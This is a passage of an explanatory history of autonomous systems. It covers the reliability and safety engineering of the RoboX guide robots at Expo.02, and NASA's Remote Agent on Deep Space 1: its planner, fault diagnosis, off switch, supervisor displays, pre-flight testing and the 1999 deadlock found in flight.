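The most complete failure record comes from Expo.02, the Swiss national exhibition. From May to October 2002, up to eleven RoboX robots shared a hall of about 315 square metres in Neuchâtel with the public. The Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne developed the robots, and its spin-off BlueBotics built them. Over 159 days they drove 3,316 kilometres, met about 686,000 visitors and ran for 13,313 hours, more than 280 times as long as RHINO ran in Bonn.

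Unlike the Pittsburgh robots, RoboX moved freely and needed no added landmarks. It found its position by matching walls and other straight edges in its laser readings to a map. All its computers were on board, so a break in the radio link did not affect its driving.

*Robox at Expo.02* (Siegwart, Arras and colleagues, 2003) describes robots that normally asked visitors at each station whether they wanted to go on to the next one. The robots offered only stations closer to the exit, to keep the crowd moving. When the hall was very full, they chose the next station without asking. Staff at the entrance limited the number of people inside well enough for the robots to spend about 95 percent of the time in the mode that gave visitors a choice.

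### Seven interventions a day

The RoboX team defined a failure as any problem that required human intervention. It excluded presses of the emergency button, which visitors could also release, and cases where staff had to move a robot that had stopped too close to an object. Critical failures stopped the robot until someone came, while uncritical ones, such as a robot no longer sending pictures to the supervisor's screen, left the tour running.

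The team counted 1,141 failures in the mobile base and its navigation system, 271 uncritical and 870 critical. The last column below scales the critical failures to ten robots each running 10.5 hours a day, or 105 robot-hours a day in total.

| Critical failure | Count | Share | MTBF | Interventions per day, ten robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost position | 504 | 58% | 26 hours | 4.0 |
| Navigation software fault | 190 | 22% | 70 hours | 1.5 |
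| Hardware fault | 176 | 20% | 76 hours | 1.4 |
| **All critical failures** | **870** | **100%** | **15 hours** | **6.9** |

The software had a mean time between failures of 70 hours, so a robot would run for almost a week of exhibition days between software faults. Counting every kind of failure, staff would have had to intervene about seven times a day with ten robots running, or once every hour and a half. The actual average was 5.5 interventions a day, because usually fewer than ten robots were running. If failures arrive at random, a single robot has an even chance of getting through a 10.5-hour day without a critical failure, and all ten would do so on about one day in a thousand.

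These figures exclude the upper part of the robot, which talked to visitors and ran on a separate Windows computer. Siegwart and colleagues report that the complete robot failed more than once an hour at first, because the software was still in testing when the exhibition opened. After the first four weeks, the MTBF was 8.6 hours, and most of the failures came from the interaction software. At that rate, ten robots would have about twelve problems a day. If each took five minutes to fix, they would occupy one attendant for an hour, which is manageable when all the robots are in one hall. If the robots were spread over ten museums, each museum would need somebody on call for roughly one problem a day.

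Even twelve a day is an undercount of interventions. Siegwart and colleagues note that visitors "very frequently" tried out the emergency button and the foam bumpers, and the two exceptions in the definition left much of the resulting work out of the statistics. The exceptions make sense for engineers evaluating their robot, but a museum planning its staffing would need the excluded cases as well.

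RoboX worked in more demanding conditions than the three older Pittsburgh guides, so the gap between its 15 hours and their 72 to 216 hours is not evidence that the older robots were better. The Pittsburgh guides averaged about a third of a kilometre a day on fixed routes. A RoboX covered about 2.6 kilometres in a 10.5-hour day, choosing its own way through a hall that often held more than a hundred people.

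### Robots that people pushed out of place

In more than half of the critical failures, a robot lost its position, and the team traced the vast majority of these cases to people who had moved a robot by hand. RoboX weighed 115 kilograms and had a switch that disconnected the motors from their amplifiers so staff could roll it out of the way. Visitors and untrained staff pushed or turned the robots without using the switch.

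This caused large errors in the odometry, probably because powered motors resist being turned, so the wheels skid while their sensors register little or no movement. The software then keeps calculating from a position the robot has already left. With the motors disconnected, the wheels roll and the sensors can track the movement. RoboX could often recover its position from the surrounding walls, even in a crowd, and the 504 cases are those in which it could not.

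The team did not discover the cause until about day 50, when someone saw a new staff member handling the robots this way. Until then, the failures had looked like a weakness in the localization software. A trial as short as RHINO's could hardly have revealed the problem, because the developers moved the robot themselves.

Siegwart and colleagues rank the causes of lost positions by frequency. The most common was staff pushing robots to clear a jam, followed by visitors copying them, then unknown causes and failures of other components. The team's label, "human misuse", is only partly fair, because the staff were pushing when robots and visitors had blocked each other, and the software was responsible for some of those jams. Each robot treated other robots as larger than they were, so two that met head-on could both stop although there was room to pass. People who then pushed a robot were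 intervening at the lowest level, and the software had no record of the push, so the robot could lose its position.

The switch had a large effect on reliability. If people had never caused a robot to lose its position, the mean time between critical failures would have risen from 15 hours to as much as 36. Removing every fault in the navigation software would have raised it only to about 20. A few minutes of training, or a handle that disconnected the motors when gripped, might therefore have improved reliability more than fixing all of those faults.

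### Watchdogs, bumpers and a second processor

Since nobody was watching any one robot closely, RoboX needed a way to stop itself even when its own software had failed. The team built this protection in layers:

1. **Obstacle avoidance.** Ten times a second, the software used readings from two laser scanners to choose a speed and direction that would not lead to a collision.
2. **Watchdogs.** A watchdog is a timer that a program must keep resetting to prove that it is still running. A safety program, itself running 50 times a second, used watchdogs to monitor the speed control and obstacle avoidance. If one of them failed, the safety program restarted it, or stopped the robot and sent an e-mail to the maintenance staff.
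3. **Bumpers.** Eight touch-sensitive bumpers surrounded the base, and the safety program had to respond to every contact.
4. **A second processor.** A small, separate chip monitored the main computer. It stopped the robot if the safety program's signal was missing for 200 milliseconds, if the robot exceeded its speed limit, if a bumper contact went unanswered or if the bumper wiring was faulty.
5. **Emergency stop.** Anyone in the hall could press a button, which the second processor also checked before it enabled the motors.

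The second processor was there to stop the robot if the main computer crashed with the motors running. It could brake without the main computer by short-circuiting the motors. It then sounded an alarm and showed the type of error on a row of lights. In the 200 milliseconds before braking began, the robot would travel 12 centimetres at its top speed of 0.6 metres per second, or 2 centimetres at its average speed of about 0.1 metres per second.

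The e-mail still had to come from the main computer. If that computer had caused the stop, the robot would be safe, but only the alarm and the lights could signal that it had stopped, and a supervisor too far away to hear or see them would not know.

Separating the computers also kept the least reliable software off the one that controlled the wheels. The Windows computer could crash while the robot was speaking without affecting obstacle avoidance, which ran on the main computer under an operating system designed for strict timing.

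In the fifth week, the temperature reached 35 °C in the hall and 90 °C near the robots' electronics, and laser scanners failed. The obstacle avoidance program kept receiving the last scan from before the failure. Its watchdog did not detect the fault because the program was still running, and the robot hit the next object in its way. The second processor could not have prevented the collision either, since it checked the robot's speed and bumpers but not whether the laser readings were current. After the collision, the team extended the safety program to cover this fault.

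At the Berlin museum, a magnetic strip in the floor surrounded the robots' area, and a sensor under each robot triggered an emergency stop if the robot crossed it. Unlike RHINO's imaginary fence, the strip would work even if the robot's estimate of its position was wrong.

Siegwart and colleagues never saw a RoboX cause a dangerous situation, and they write that visitors typically provoked the collisions that occurred. The scanner failure was an exception. Low speed was probably as important to the safety record as any of the electronics.

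### Why Pittsburgh gave up its robots

By April 2002 all four Carnegie Mellon robots were out of service, though they had not become unsafe or unreliable. At least one of them, Chips, had taught visitors effectively. When outside evaluators tested adults before and after its tours, the share who knew whether all dinosaurs had lived in the same period rose from 50 to 92 percent, and the share who knew whether all the bones in the hall were real rose from 36 to 52 percent. But only 4 percent of visitors stayed with Chips for half an hour or more, compared with 40 percent on a human guide's tour.

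Running the robots cost the Carnegie Museum of Natural History more than $10,000 a year in labour and parts, mainly new batteries every three months. The robots recharged themselves, so nobody had to plug them in, but the batteries still wore out. Nourbakhsh considered the educational results necessary to justify this spending, but not sufficient.

The costs were also hard to share among many customers. Mobot, the company founded to develop the Chips technology, priced its system at $200,000. Only a handful of museums were large enough to buy one, and they took years to decide. Mobot won several orders, but after the dot-com crash it could not raise the money to keep operating until more came in, and it took on odd jobs to cover its monthly bills.

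The robots also lost their champion when Jay Apt, a former astronaut, left the museum. He had been its director when Chips arrived, and the robots were his idea. No other executive took up their cause. The staff had meanwhile grown used to a 300-pound machine moving among them every day, so its removal was mainly a logistical relief. *The Mobot Museum Robot Installations* (Nourbakhsh, Kunz and Willeke, 2003) presents the story as a warning to anyone planning a similar project. Chips and three other robots from the series later became exhibits in roboworld at the Carnegie Science Center, according to Carnegie Museums' *Closer Look*.

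## Remote Agent: how control of Deep Space 1 was divided, 1995–1999

NASA launched the Deep Space 1 probe in October 1998 to test twelve new technologies. One was Remote Agent, software that could plan the spacecraft's activities, carry out the plans and deal with faults. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in Pasadena, which managed the mission for NASA, developed the software with NASA's Ames Research Center. People on Earth could help the spacecraft only by radio. In May 1999 it was nearly 120 million kilometres away, according to JPL, so a signal took between six and seven minutes each way.

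### From timed sequences to goals

Operators traditionally control a distant spacecraft with a sequence, a list of commands each with a scheduled time. *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent*, by Pell, Sawyer and colleagues, describes how a ground team prepares and uses one. Mission planners first decide which observations to make and when. Engineers turn this plan into commands, such as switching on a device or pointing the antenna at Earth, and often run them on a simulator to predict what the spacecraft will do. They then transmit dozens or hundreds of commands together, and a program on board issues each one at its scheduled time. Afterwards, specialists compare the predictions with the telemetry, the measurements the spacecraft sends back.

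The onboard program cannot rewrite the sequence. If a fault makes the sequence unworkable, the spacecraft usually abandons it and goes into safe mode, and the planned observations are lost. *The New Millennium Remote Agent* (Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues, 1998) puts the ground crew of a mission like Cassini, the Saturn probe launched in 1997, at 100 to 300 people, and attributes its size mainly to the need to respond to extraordinary situations.

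Cassini would have to brake into orbit around Saturn without help from Earth. Its engineers therefore wrote a sequence that the software could restart on the backup engine, after recalculating how much braking remained. The sequence worked only for that manoeuvre on that spacecraft. In 1995 JPL engineers gave artificial intelligence researchers five months to demonstrate a more general solution. The researchers' prototype planned and completed a simulated arrival at Saturn despite many kinds of faults, which earned it a place on Deep Space 1.

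Remote Agent was originally going to be part of the probe's main flight software. But in March 1997, the project switched to software from the Mars Pathfinder mission and cut Remote Agent back to an experiment of at most six days.

Under goal-based commanding, operators specify the results they want and the software chooses the commands. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) gives the example of a request to photograph certain asteroids in the coming week and keep the engine thrusting 90 percent of the time. It defines a goal as a state that the software must maintain for a given period. If a heater has to run from noon until two o'clock, a timed sequence sends the "on" command at noon and the "off" command at two. If the heater cuts out at one, software given the goal of keeping it on turns it back on.

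Supervisors, however, no longer know exactly what the spacecraft is doing at a given moment. Pell and colleagues point out that supervisors can't work this out even from the current plan, because it leaves some timing and detail open. An activity that starts ten minutes late may be a sign of trouble or just an ordinary adjustment.

### The four parts of Remote Agent

The mission manager stored the long-term goals in a file that operators could edit by radio. It selected the goals for the next planning period, typically several days.

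The **planner/scheduler** turned those goals into a plan, using a model of the spacecraft and its operating rules. For example, the ion engine needed about 2,400 watts and a constant direction while thrusting, and the spacecraft could not take pictures during thrust. The planner searched for an arrangement of activities that satisfied all the rules, backtracking when it reached a dead end. It took 50 to 90 minutes to produce a plan of 15 to 25 activities, using about a quarter of the spacecraft's processor.

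The **Smart Executive** carried out the plan. It broke each task into commands, ran several tasks in parallel and checked that the required states held. Because start and finish times were flexible, it could handle small delays without a new plan.

**Livingstone** diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. It received a copy of every command and the sensor readings, and searched for the most likely combination of component states that would explain both. If current still flowed after a command to switch off a device, Livingstone's model allowed for either a stuck switch or a faulty current sensor.

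Each component model also had an "unknown" failure state, which matched any behaviour that the other states could not explain. Livingstone could therefore detect a failure that no engineer had foreseen, provided the failure changed a sensor's readings. The self-checks on the Pittsburgh museum robots, by contrast, covered only the faults their programmers had thought of.

Remote Agent sent its commands to the ordinary flight software, which remained the control layer. In the experiment, Remote Agent commanded the ion engine, the camera, navigation, attitude control (which way the spacecraft points) and a set of power switches.

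### From an hour a day to a single command

Bernard and colleagues gave Remote Agent only two goals for the flight: one hour of orbit determination every day and at most 12 hours of thrust. Orbit determination means working out where the spacecraft is and where it is heading. Deep Space 1 did this by photographing asteroids, whose apparent positions against the more distant stars depend on the spacecraft's position.

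The mission manager passed the goal to the planner. According to the planner's model, orbit determination required pictures of asteroids, but the model did not specify which ones, so the planner queried the navigation software, which supplied the targets. If time was too short for all of them, the planner could drop those with the lowest priority.

For each remaining asteroid, the planner scheduled a camera task. The camera had to point at the asteroid throughout the task, so the planner inserted a turn if the spacecraft would be facing elsewhere. The attitude control software gave the planner the length of the turn and checked whether the turn was allowed.

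The executive then started the turn and waited for it to finish. While the spacecraft held its new direction, the executive expanded the camera task into individual snapshots, sent the commands one at a time and made sure the camera stayed on. The turn to the next asteroid could begin only when the pictures were complete.

People had chosen the hour a day and written the rules, but they did not pick the asteroids or the times of the turns, and no one approved the finished plan. Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000) note in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* that people had no opportunity to intervene between planning and execution. This is close to level 7 on the ten-level scale of automation, at which the computer acts and then informs the person.

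### From a quick repair to a call for help

Suppose the executive commands the camera to switch on before a set of pictures, but the sensors show no current. Remote Agent could respond in three stages.

1. **Repair within the plan.** Livingstone works out the most likely cause and recommends an action, such as repeating the command or resetting a device. The executive carries it out and Livingstone checks the result. If the repair succeeds within the time allowed for the task, the plan continues.
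2. **A new plan.** If no repair works, Livingstone reports the camera as unusable. The executive discards the rest of the plan and puts the spacecraft into a standby state, in which it can remain safely. The planner then makes a new plan for whatever goals are still possible without the camera.
3. **Help from Earth.** Remote Agent stops planning and waits for people. In the full design, which Deep Space 1 flew only in part, Pell and colleagues list three reasons for this: the planner can't find a plan, its models do not cover the situation, or plans keep failing.

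Chips had used a similar approach in Pittsburgh, retrying a failed task before it paged anyone. On Deep Space 1, though, a simple reset could cause a second problem, because the mechanism that swivelled the engine and the one that turned the solar panels shared an electronics board. Resetting the board to restore contact with the engine mechanism also interrupted control of the panels. Livingstone therefore had to account for the spacecraft's other current goals when searching for a repair.

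Unlike safe mode, standby did not count as a fault in the flight software, and Remote Agent could leave it without permission from Earth. The flight software had its own fault protection, with slightly higher thresholds so that Remote Agent could respond first. If Remote Agent took too long, fault protection would shut it down and handle the fault itself.

Operators could also correct a diagnosis. In the full design, once Remote Agent had declared a device failed, only a message from the ground could restore it to use. If operators sent this message too early, the software would try the device, find that it still didn't work and repeat the diagnosis, which wasted time but did no lasting harm. Operators could also mark a working device as unusable, for instance to save a degraded data recorder for an important observation.

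### Three ways to use it

Engineers did not have to hand over all the planning at once. Remote Agent had three main modes:

| Mode | Work on the ground | Work on board |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional sequence | People write the commands and their times | The executive issues the commands |
| Plan made on the ground | People make and check the plan, by hand or with a copy of the planner | The executive expands the tasks into commands and handles small faults with Livingstone |
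| Planning on board | People set the goals | The planner makes the plan, the executive carries it out, and the planner makes a new one if it fails |

At intermediate settings, operators could specify part of a plan in detail and let the planner complete it, or send immediate commands that bypassed the executive.

Pell and colleagues call this variable autonomy, a form of adjustable autonomy. Their aim was to "minimize the necessity, but maximize the capability, for human interaction". In their example of a mission to Pluto, software might run the ten-year cruise while people plan the one-day flyby by hand. Leaving rare, difficult cases to people also reduces how much knowledge programmers have to build into the software.

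The original flight plan used the modes to build confidence. Remote Agent would first execute a plan made on the ground for 12 hours, without using the ion engine, and then run for six days with planning on board. In March 1999 the project limited thrusting to 12 hours and prohibited switching off the camera because of concerns about temperature. The team then shortened the six-day run to two days.

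An operator who intervened while an on-board plan was running could cause the plan to fail. For example, if the operator changed a setting so that the spacecraft turned more slowly, a turn for which the planner had allowed 15 minutes might need 20 and run out of time. Immediate commands ran alongside the plan without any check for conflicts, so operators were responsible for the consequences. Pell and colleagues recommended sending such changes as goals instead, so that the planner could schedule them and take them into account.

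### The off switch

A small program called the RAX manager, after the Remote Agent Experiment, was part of the flight software from launch and carried every message between that software and Remote Agent. A start message unpacked Remote Agent and gave it control, a stop message ended the experiment in an orderly way, and an abort message killed it. While Remote Agent was off, the manager discarded messages addressed to it, so the rest of the flight software could operate as if the experiment did not exist.

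Either the ground or the spacecraft's own fault protection could therefore disable the whole experiment with a single command. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, by Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, describes this tight control as important in persuading the Deep Space 1 project that ground controllers could easily regain command.

Ground controllers could not switch Remote Agent off quickly, however. A fault report and the resulting command would together take about 13 minutes to travel, and people also needed time to decide. While the spacecraft pointed its camera at asteroids, it could not communicate with Earth, so only the on-board fault protection could switch Remote Agent off.

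Even with a reliable switch, Remote Agent might do harm before anyone used the switch, by taking too much memory, processor time or radio capacity, or by issuing an improper command. The team tested the resource limits with a script that deliberately consumed those resources. To guard against improper commands, the spacecraft's subsystem engineers reviewed records of normal runs, and software checked the commands against the flight rules.

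### What supervisors could see

The spacecraft team was least comfortable with the planner, so the Remote Agent team ran an identical copy on the ground. The copy used telemetry from the spacecraft and was connected to a testbed with the same navigation and attitude software. Operators could use it to predict how the onboard planner would perform, but the accuracy of the prediction depended on how closely the two planners' inputs matched.

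The team also produced a predicted-events file, which listed the high-level actions Remote Agent was due to take and the low-level commands it would issue. The file was less precise than the timetable of a conventional sequence because the exact times could shift. The team used it mainly to plan staffing. If the spacecraft was due to turn in the afternoon, for example, the attitude control specialists would know when to be at their desks.

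During the experiment, Remote Agent transmitted a short message whenever something significant happened, an average of only ten bits per second. Several displays turned these messages into answers to different questions:

- **PacketView** listed the messages one per line and marked gaps where some had gone missing.
- **ExecView** showed which activities were still to come, running, finished or overdue, and calculated how a delay would affect later ones.
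- **PS Graph** plotted the planner's progress. A steady diagonal meant the search was advancing, while a line that kept returning to the same depth meant it was backtracking and might not finish in time.
- **Stanley** showed a diagram of the hardware, with colours from blue and green for healthy parts to red for permanent failures. It relied on a ground copy of Livingstone to work out the full state of the spacecraft from the few values in the telemetry.

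Many of the messages made sense only in combination with earlier ones, so a lost message could make a display inaccurate. ExecView could not handle such gaps, and in flight it showed some wrong information about the state of the plan. A supervisor also had to rule out a communication problem before concluding that an overdue activity had failed.

Most of the displays came late in the project. Bernard and colleagues found that only the ones that presented or interpreted the data in the most obvious way were highly valuable. PS Graph, one of the simplest, surprised them with how much it revealed about the planner.

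### Testing a planner whose plans nobody approves

Because no human checked finished plans, much of the assurance had to come from tests before the flight. Smith and colleagues distinguish two ways a planner can fail, by producing an incorrect plan or by producing no plan within the time limit. Spacecraft engineers reviewed the requirements in plain English, and programmers translated them into formal logic so that software could check each test plan. Even so, running and analysing 289 cases took six work-weeks, largely because people had to examine the results and update the tests whenever the model changed.

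The team spread its tests over several tiers of equipment:

| Testbed | Processor speed relative to flight | Substitute for the spacecraft | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unix workstation | 35 times | The team's simple simulator | 269 of the planner, repeated for six releases |
| Babybed | 7 times | The team's simple simulator | More than 300, repeated for six releases |
| Papabed | Same | Deep Space 1's own simulators | 10, run once |
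| Hotbench | Same | Spare flight hardware and simulators | 10, repeated for two releases |
| Deep Space 1 testbed | Same | Spare flight hardware and simulators | 2, on the final release |

Another machine, the Radbed, combined the simple simulator with a flight processor. The simple simulator could skip idle time and finish a six-day scenario in less than an hour. On the Hotbench, which other teams also needed, ten tests took four weeks. The Remote Agent team therefore ran unusual cases on the simpler machines and reserved the realistic ones mostly for normal operation and safety checks.

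Bernard and colleagues justified this by pointing out that Remote Agent exchanged the same kinds of messages with every testbed. That is a good argument for the planner's logic, which hardly depends on the hardware, but a weaker one for faults that depend on the exact timing of events. None of the testbed tiers exposed the timing fault that stalled the executive in flight.

### 88 cases for 172,800 moments

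The team could not test every input to the planner, so at first it chose cases in which every pair of selected settings occurred together at least once. This uncovered many bugs but missed some that depended on three settings at once, such as engine start-up time, the time until the next pictures and the length of a turn. Testers had also assumed that turns took at most 20 minutes, but real ones could take more than an hour. Compressing the scenario to two days made planning even harder because it removed spare time between activities.

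By then it was too late to redo the whole test programme, so the team concentrated on the time at which a fault might force a new plan. A new plan might have to start at any of the 172,800 seconds in two days. Plans that start one second apart usually have the same structure. If pictures are due at three o'clock, for instance, a plan that starts at 1:00:00 will contain the same activities in the same order as one that starts at 1:00:01. The structure changes only at certain boundaries, such as the last moment when the spacecraft can still turn towards an asteroid in time.

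The engineers used their knowledge of the planner's model to identify 25 boundaries by hand, then tested 88 start times at, near or between them, or about one in every 2,000 possible times. The tests revealed two new bugs. From the results, the team estimated that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5 percent of start times, or roughly 14 minutes of the two days, and prepared procedures for continuing the experiment if a fault occurred during those minutes.

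The method depends on a complete list of boundaries. If the engineers missed one, the planner might behave differently beyond it without any of the 88 tests showing this.

### Why a known bug could be safer than its repair

Between April 1997 and April 1999, developers and testers filed 580 problem reports. Most described bugs or requested changes, and a few were reminders. The planner accounted for 233, the executive for 100 and Livingstone for 85. The rest involved the simulators, connections and other parts. Nayak and colleagues say that more than 800 bugs were resolved in six months. The higher figure may include bugs that developers fixed without filing a report, which they say happened often.

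Until the end of 1998, the team generally fixed the bugs it found. From January 1999, every proposed fix went to a change control board of senior team members, who examined the lines of code involved and voted. The board rejected 18 of 66 requests, or 27 percent. It became stricter as the flight approached, rejecting 6 of the last 10.

Suppose the planner fails whenever a turn longer than an hour comes just before the engine starts. If the team leaves the bug in place, operators can choose goals that never produce this combination, and all the earlier tests still apply to the software. Changing the search to remove the bug may affect every plan, including those that used to work. The team would have to repeat the tests to rule this out, and by the spring of 1999 it had too little time on the realistic testbeds to do so.

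The board often chose to leave a bug in place and restrict the software's inputs instead. This was reasonable as long as the team knew what triggered the bug and could prevent those conditions. A real fault could still force a new plan at a bad time, so the team took great care over the 88 start times. Restricting the inputs also returned some work to operators, who now had to keep the software away from situations it could not handle.

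The operators rehearsed twice before the flight. In these rehearsals, the Hotbench took the place of the spacecraft and sent its data to mission control. The first rehearsal covered the start-up procedure and the first several hours of the 12-hour run. The second covered the entire two-day scenario, and the operators watched the key events and took breaks in between.

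## Remote Agent in flight, May 1999, and what followed

The Deep Space 1 project had set aside three weeks for Remote Agent, starting on 10 May 1999. On 6 May a fault put the spacecraft into safe mode, and engineers needed about a week to restore it. The project also took back the third week to prepare for an asteroid encounter in July. Only the week of 17 May remained, so the project agreed to skip the 12-hour run, in which Remote Agent would have executed a plan made on the ground, and go straight to a two-day run with planning on board. Bernard and colleagues took this as strong evidence of the project's confidence. Skipping the shorter run also left more time to repeat the longer one if something went wrong.

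### The first twenty hours

Rayman (1999), the chief mission engineer, wrote in *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* that operators handed over control on Monday morning by transmitting a single command, RX2DYX01. At 11:04 a.m. Pacific time, telemetry confirmed that the two-day scenario had started.

The team followed the planner's search for its first plan on PS Graph. The planner backtracked much more than it had the day before, when the team ran the same scenario on the Papabed, a ground testbed with the same processor as the spacecraft. Conditions should have been practically identical, and at first nobody could explain the difference. The planner still produced a correct plan. The team later discovered that the spacecraft and the Papabed had different files of asteroid targets, so the two planners had worked on slightly different problems.

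Bernard and colleagues count this as a success because the planner coped with goals that had changed at the last minute. The team had also made a mistake in preparing the test by not noticing that the two planners' inputs differed.

The team next simulated a fault, since it could not rely on hardware to fail on schedule. It fed Remote Agent false readings indicating that the camera's power switch was stuck on. After several attempts to switch the camera off, Remote Agent treated the fault as permanent and made a new plan that left the camera on and allowed for the power it used. The team also used the simulated fault to keep Remote Agent from switching off the camera, which the project had forbidden it to do.

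Remote Agent then turned the spacecraft towards its target asteroids, photographed them while out of contact with Earth, and started the ion engine. At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, 20 hours into the run, the team realised that Remote Agent had not commanded the engine to shut down as expected.

### Diagnosing a program that was still running

The spacecraft was healthy, and Remote Agent appeared to be running. Its components sent regular "heartbeat" messages, but a heartbeat shows only that a program is active, not that it is making progress. The watchdog on RoboX had the same limitation when the robot's obstacle avoidance program kept running on an old laser scan. On Deep Space 1, people noticed the problem because they knew a shutdown was due.

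Remote Agent also transmitted a record of the messages between its components, from which the team could rule out two simpler explanations, that the executive had abandoned the plan or that it had failed to send just one command. The executive had stopped partway through the plan in a way nobody had anticipated. About 2,000 members of the public were following the run through automatic e-mails, but these did not describe the real problem accurately because programmers had written them for the expected events and the simulated faults.

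The executive could still accept low-level commands, and the team used them to get more information. Ron Garret, who led the executive's development at JPL and was then called Erann Gat, described the process years later in *LISP in Space*, a podcast interview with Bell. Remote Agent was written mainly in Lisp, a programming language that lets a programmer type an expression into a running program and see the result. This took much longer on Deep Space 1 than at a desk, because the team argued over each batch of commands in a conference room, several layers of management approved it, and a trained operator transmitted it. The team first requested a list of all the running processes and what each was waiting for. According to Garret, the problem was obvious almost immediately from the list, because one process was waiting for something that should already have happened.

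SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999) reports that operators sent the command to halt the experiment at 4:10 p.m. on Tuesday. They had left the software running for nine hours after noticing the fault. A signal's round trip took only about 13 minutes, so discussion, approval and analysis probably took up most of that time. The team estimated that Remote Agent had met 70 percent of its objectives by then. The remaining 30 percent required an executive that could carry out a plan. The team also now had the data it needed to find the bug.

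Garret tells the end of the story differently. He told Bell that the team sent the missing event, got the executive moving again and let the scenario continue. In *Lisping at JPL* (2002), he also wrote that the team had fixed the bug during the two days. The accounts from 1999 and 2000 agree that operators halted the run and that no repair went to the spacecraft. These earlier accounts are better evidence, since Garret calls his memory of the details fuzzy and recalls an hour-long round trip for the signal.

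JPL's press release *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) credits Remote Agent with providing all the clues to the bug. This is generous, because although Remote Agent supplied the data, people had to ask for some of it and work out what it meant.

### How two threads came to wait for each other

A thread is a sequence of instructions that a program can run alongside others. Threads that share a processor take turns, and the system may switch from one to another at almost any point.

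Suppose thread A must wait for a signal from thread B, and B must then wait for a reply from A. A counter goes up by one whenever B signals. Before sleeping, A compares the counter with the last value it recorded. If the counter has changed, B signalled while A was busy, so A carries on. Otherwise, A sleeps until B's next signal.

| Step | Usual order | Order that causes the failure |
|---|---|---|
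| 1 | A checks the counter, which is still at 4 | A checks the counter, which is still at 4 |
| 2 | A goes to sleep | B signals and the counter rises to 5, but A is still awake, so the signal wakes nobody |
| 3 | B signals, the counter rises to 5 and A wakes up | B goes to sleep until A signals |
| 4 | B goes to sleep until A signals | A goes to sleep because of what it found in step 1 |
| 5 | A does its work and signals, which wakes B | Both threads stay asleep |

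Programmers call this final state a deadlock, and they call the dependence on which thread gets there first a race condition. The remedy is a critical section, a stretch of code that other threads cannot interrupt. If A checks the counter and goes to sleep within one critical section, B can signal only before the check or after A is asleep. In the first case A finds a 5, and in the second the signal wakes it. The executive's programmers had left this critical section out.

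The failure occurs only if B signals in the brief gap between A's check and A's sleep. Nicola Muscettola of the Remote Agent team told JPL that the software had run about 3,000 times on Earth without showing the bug. If every run had carried the same risk, 3,000 clean runs would put that risk at no more than about one in 1,000 per run, with 95 percent confidence. Yet the deadlock occurred on the first flight. This could have been very bad luck, but the timing on the spacecraft probably made the failure more likely. Most of the ground tests had used faster computers and a simple simulator, and the order in which threads run is highly sensitive to such differences.

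### A repair that stayed on Earth

By late Tuesday afternoon the team had identified the missing critical section, and it quickly wrote a patch. Over about ten hours that night, it designed a six-hour scenario for the remaining objectives and tested the scenario and the patch together on the Papabed. On Wednesday the Deep Space 1 project approved the new scenario but refused to send the patch, because one night of testing was not enough to build confidence in it. The team also considered the deadlock very unlikely to recur in six hours.

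That estimate relied on experience with the ground testbeds, which had just proved unreliable for predicting how the software would behave on the spacecraft. Still, a second deadlock would have done little harm. The first had done no damage, operators could stop the software with one command, and the team had prepared a procedure for meeting most of the remaining objectives even if the deadlock recurred. But a mistake in the patch might have caused a failure that nobody had seen before. The team's change control board had reasoned the same way when it left known bugs in place that spring.

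The speed of the redesign is good evidence for goal-based commanding. Pandu Nayak, deputy manager of Remote Agent's development at NASA's Ames Research Center, told JPL that without onboard planning, the ground team would have needed days to write a new plan.

### The second run

Remote Agent took control again on Friday 21 May, from 7:15 a.m. to 1:30 p.m. This time the team simulated three faults. Together with Monday's camera fault, they tested four kinds of response:

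| Simulated fault | Diagnosis | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Camera switch stuck on | Permanent failure, after repeated attempts to switch it off | Make a new plan with the camera on |
| Electronics unit not responding | A failure that a reset can clear | Reset the unit |
| False sensor reading | The sensor has failed, but the device it measures has not | Continue using the device |
| Thruster valve stuck closed | One of two valves is stuck | Switch to a control mode that uses other thrusters |

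Livingstone could not determine which of the two thruster valves had stuck, but the same change of control mode would solve the problem either way.

Remote Agent responded correctly to all four faults, but the team had chosen them in advance and modelled the hardware involved. Livingstone's models covered switches, sensors, thrusters and the ion engine, but not the executive's own threads. Livingstone therefore could not diagnose the deadlock, and people had to do it.

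A second real problem occurred on Friday while Remote Agent was starting the ion engine. A reading that should have confirmed a change in the engine's state was lost between the flight software and the RAX manager, the program that passed messages to Remote Agent. Remote Agent stopped the start-up sequence, and from then on its estimate of the engine's state was wrong. Nayak and colleagues consider the decision to stop correct because Remote Agent had received no confirmation. The mismatch was harmless, and the rest of the scenario continued.

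The team had known that Remote Agent was vulnerable to lost messages. If the flight software had repeated its readings at regular intervals, the next reading would have corrected the estimate, but the team had considered this beyond the scope of an experiment. The team never found out why the message disappeared. The ExecView display on the ground had the same weakness, so a lost message could mislead a supervisor as well as the software on board.

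### What a model checker had found in 1997

Two years before the flight, a group at Ames had used SPIN, a model checker, to find a bug of the same kind in another part of the executive. A test runs a program in whatever order its threads happen to take, whereas a model checker works through every possible order in a simplified model of the program. If an order breaks a stated rule, the checker lists the steps that led to the violation. *Formal analysis of a space-craft controller using SPIN* (Havelund, Lowry and Penix, 2001) documents the work, and *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* (Havelund, Lowry and colleagues) connects it with the bug in flight.

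The group examined how the executive kept tasks from interfering with each other. For example, a task that takes pictures requires the camera to be on, so it locks the "camera on" state to prevent other tasks from switching the camera off. A monitoring program compares these locks with the actual state of the spacecraft. If the camera fails, the program must interrupt every task that depends on it.

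The researchers reduced about 3,000 lines of Lisp to a 500-line model with a small number of tasks, and stated two rules:

- A task must release all its locks before it ends.
- If a locked condition stops being true, every task that depends on it must end.

SPIN took between half a second and 20 seconds to explore each version of the model, which had up to 200,000 states. The group used it to find five errors. One broke the rule on releasing locks, three broke the rule on ending tasks, and the fifth only made the program do some work twice.

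In one of the errors, the monitoring program checked its counters, found nothing new and went to sleep. If the camera failed after the check but just before the program slept, the program missed the signal, and the task could keep trying to take pictures with the failed camera. The flight bug had the same gap between checking and sleeping, and the researchers recommended the same repair, a critical section. Another error could occur if the monitoring program interrupted a task that was releasing a lock, because the task would then end with the lock still in place.

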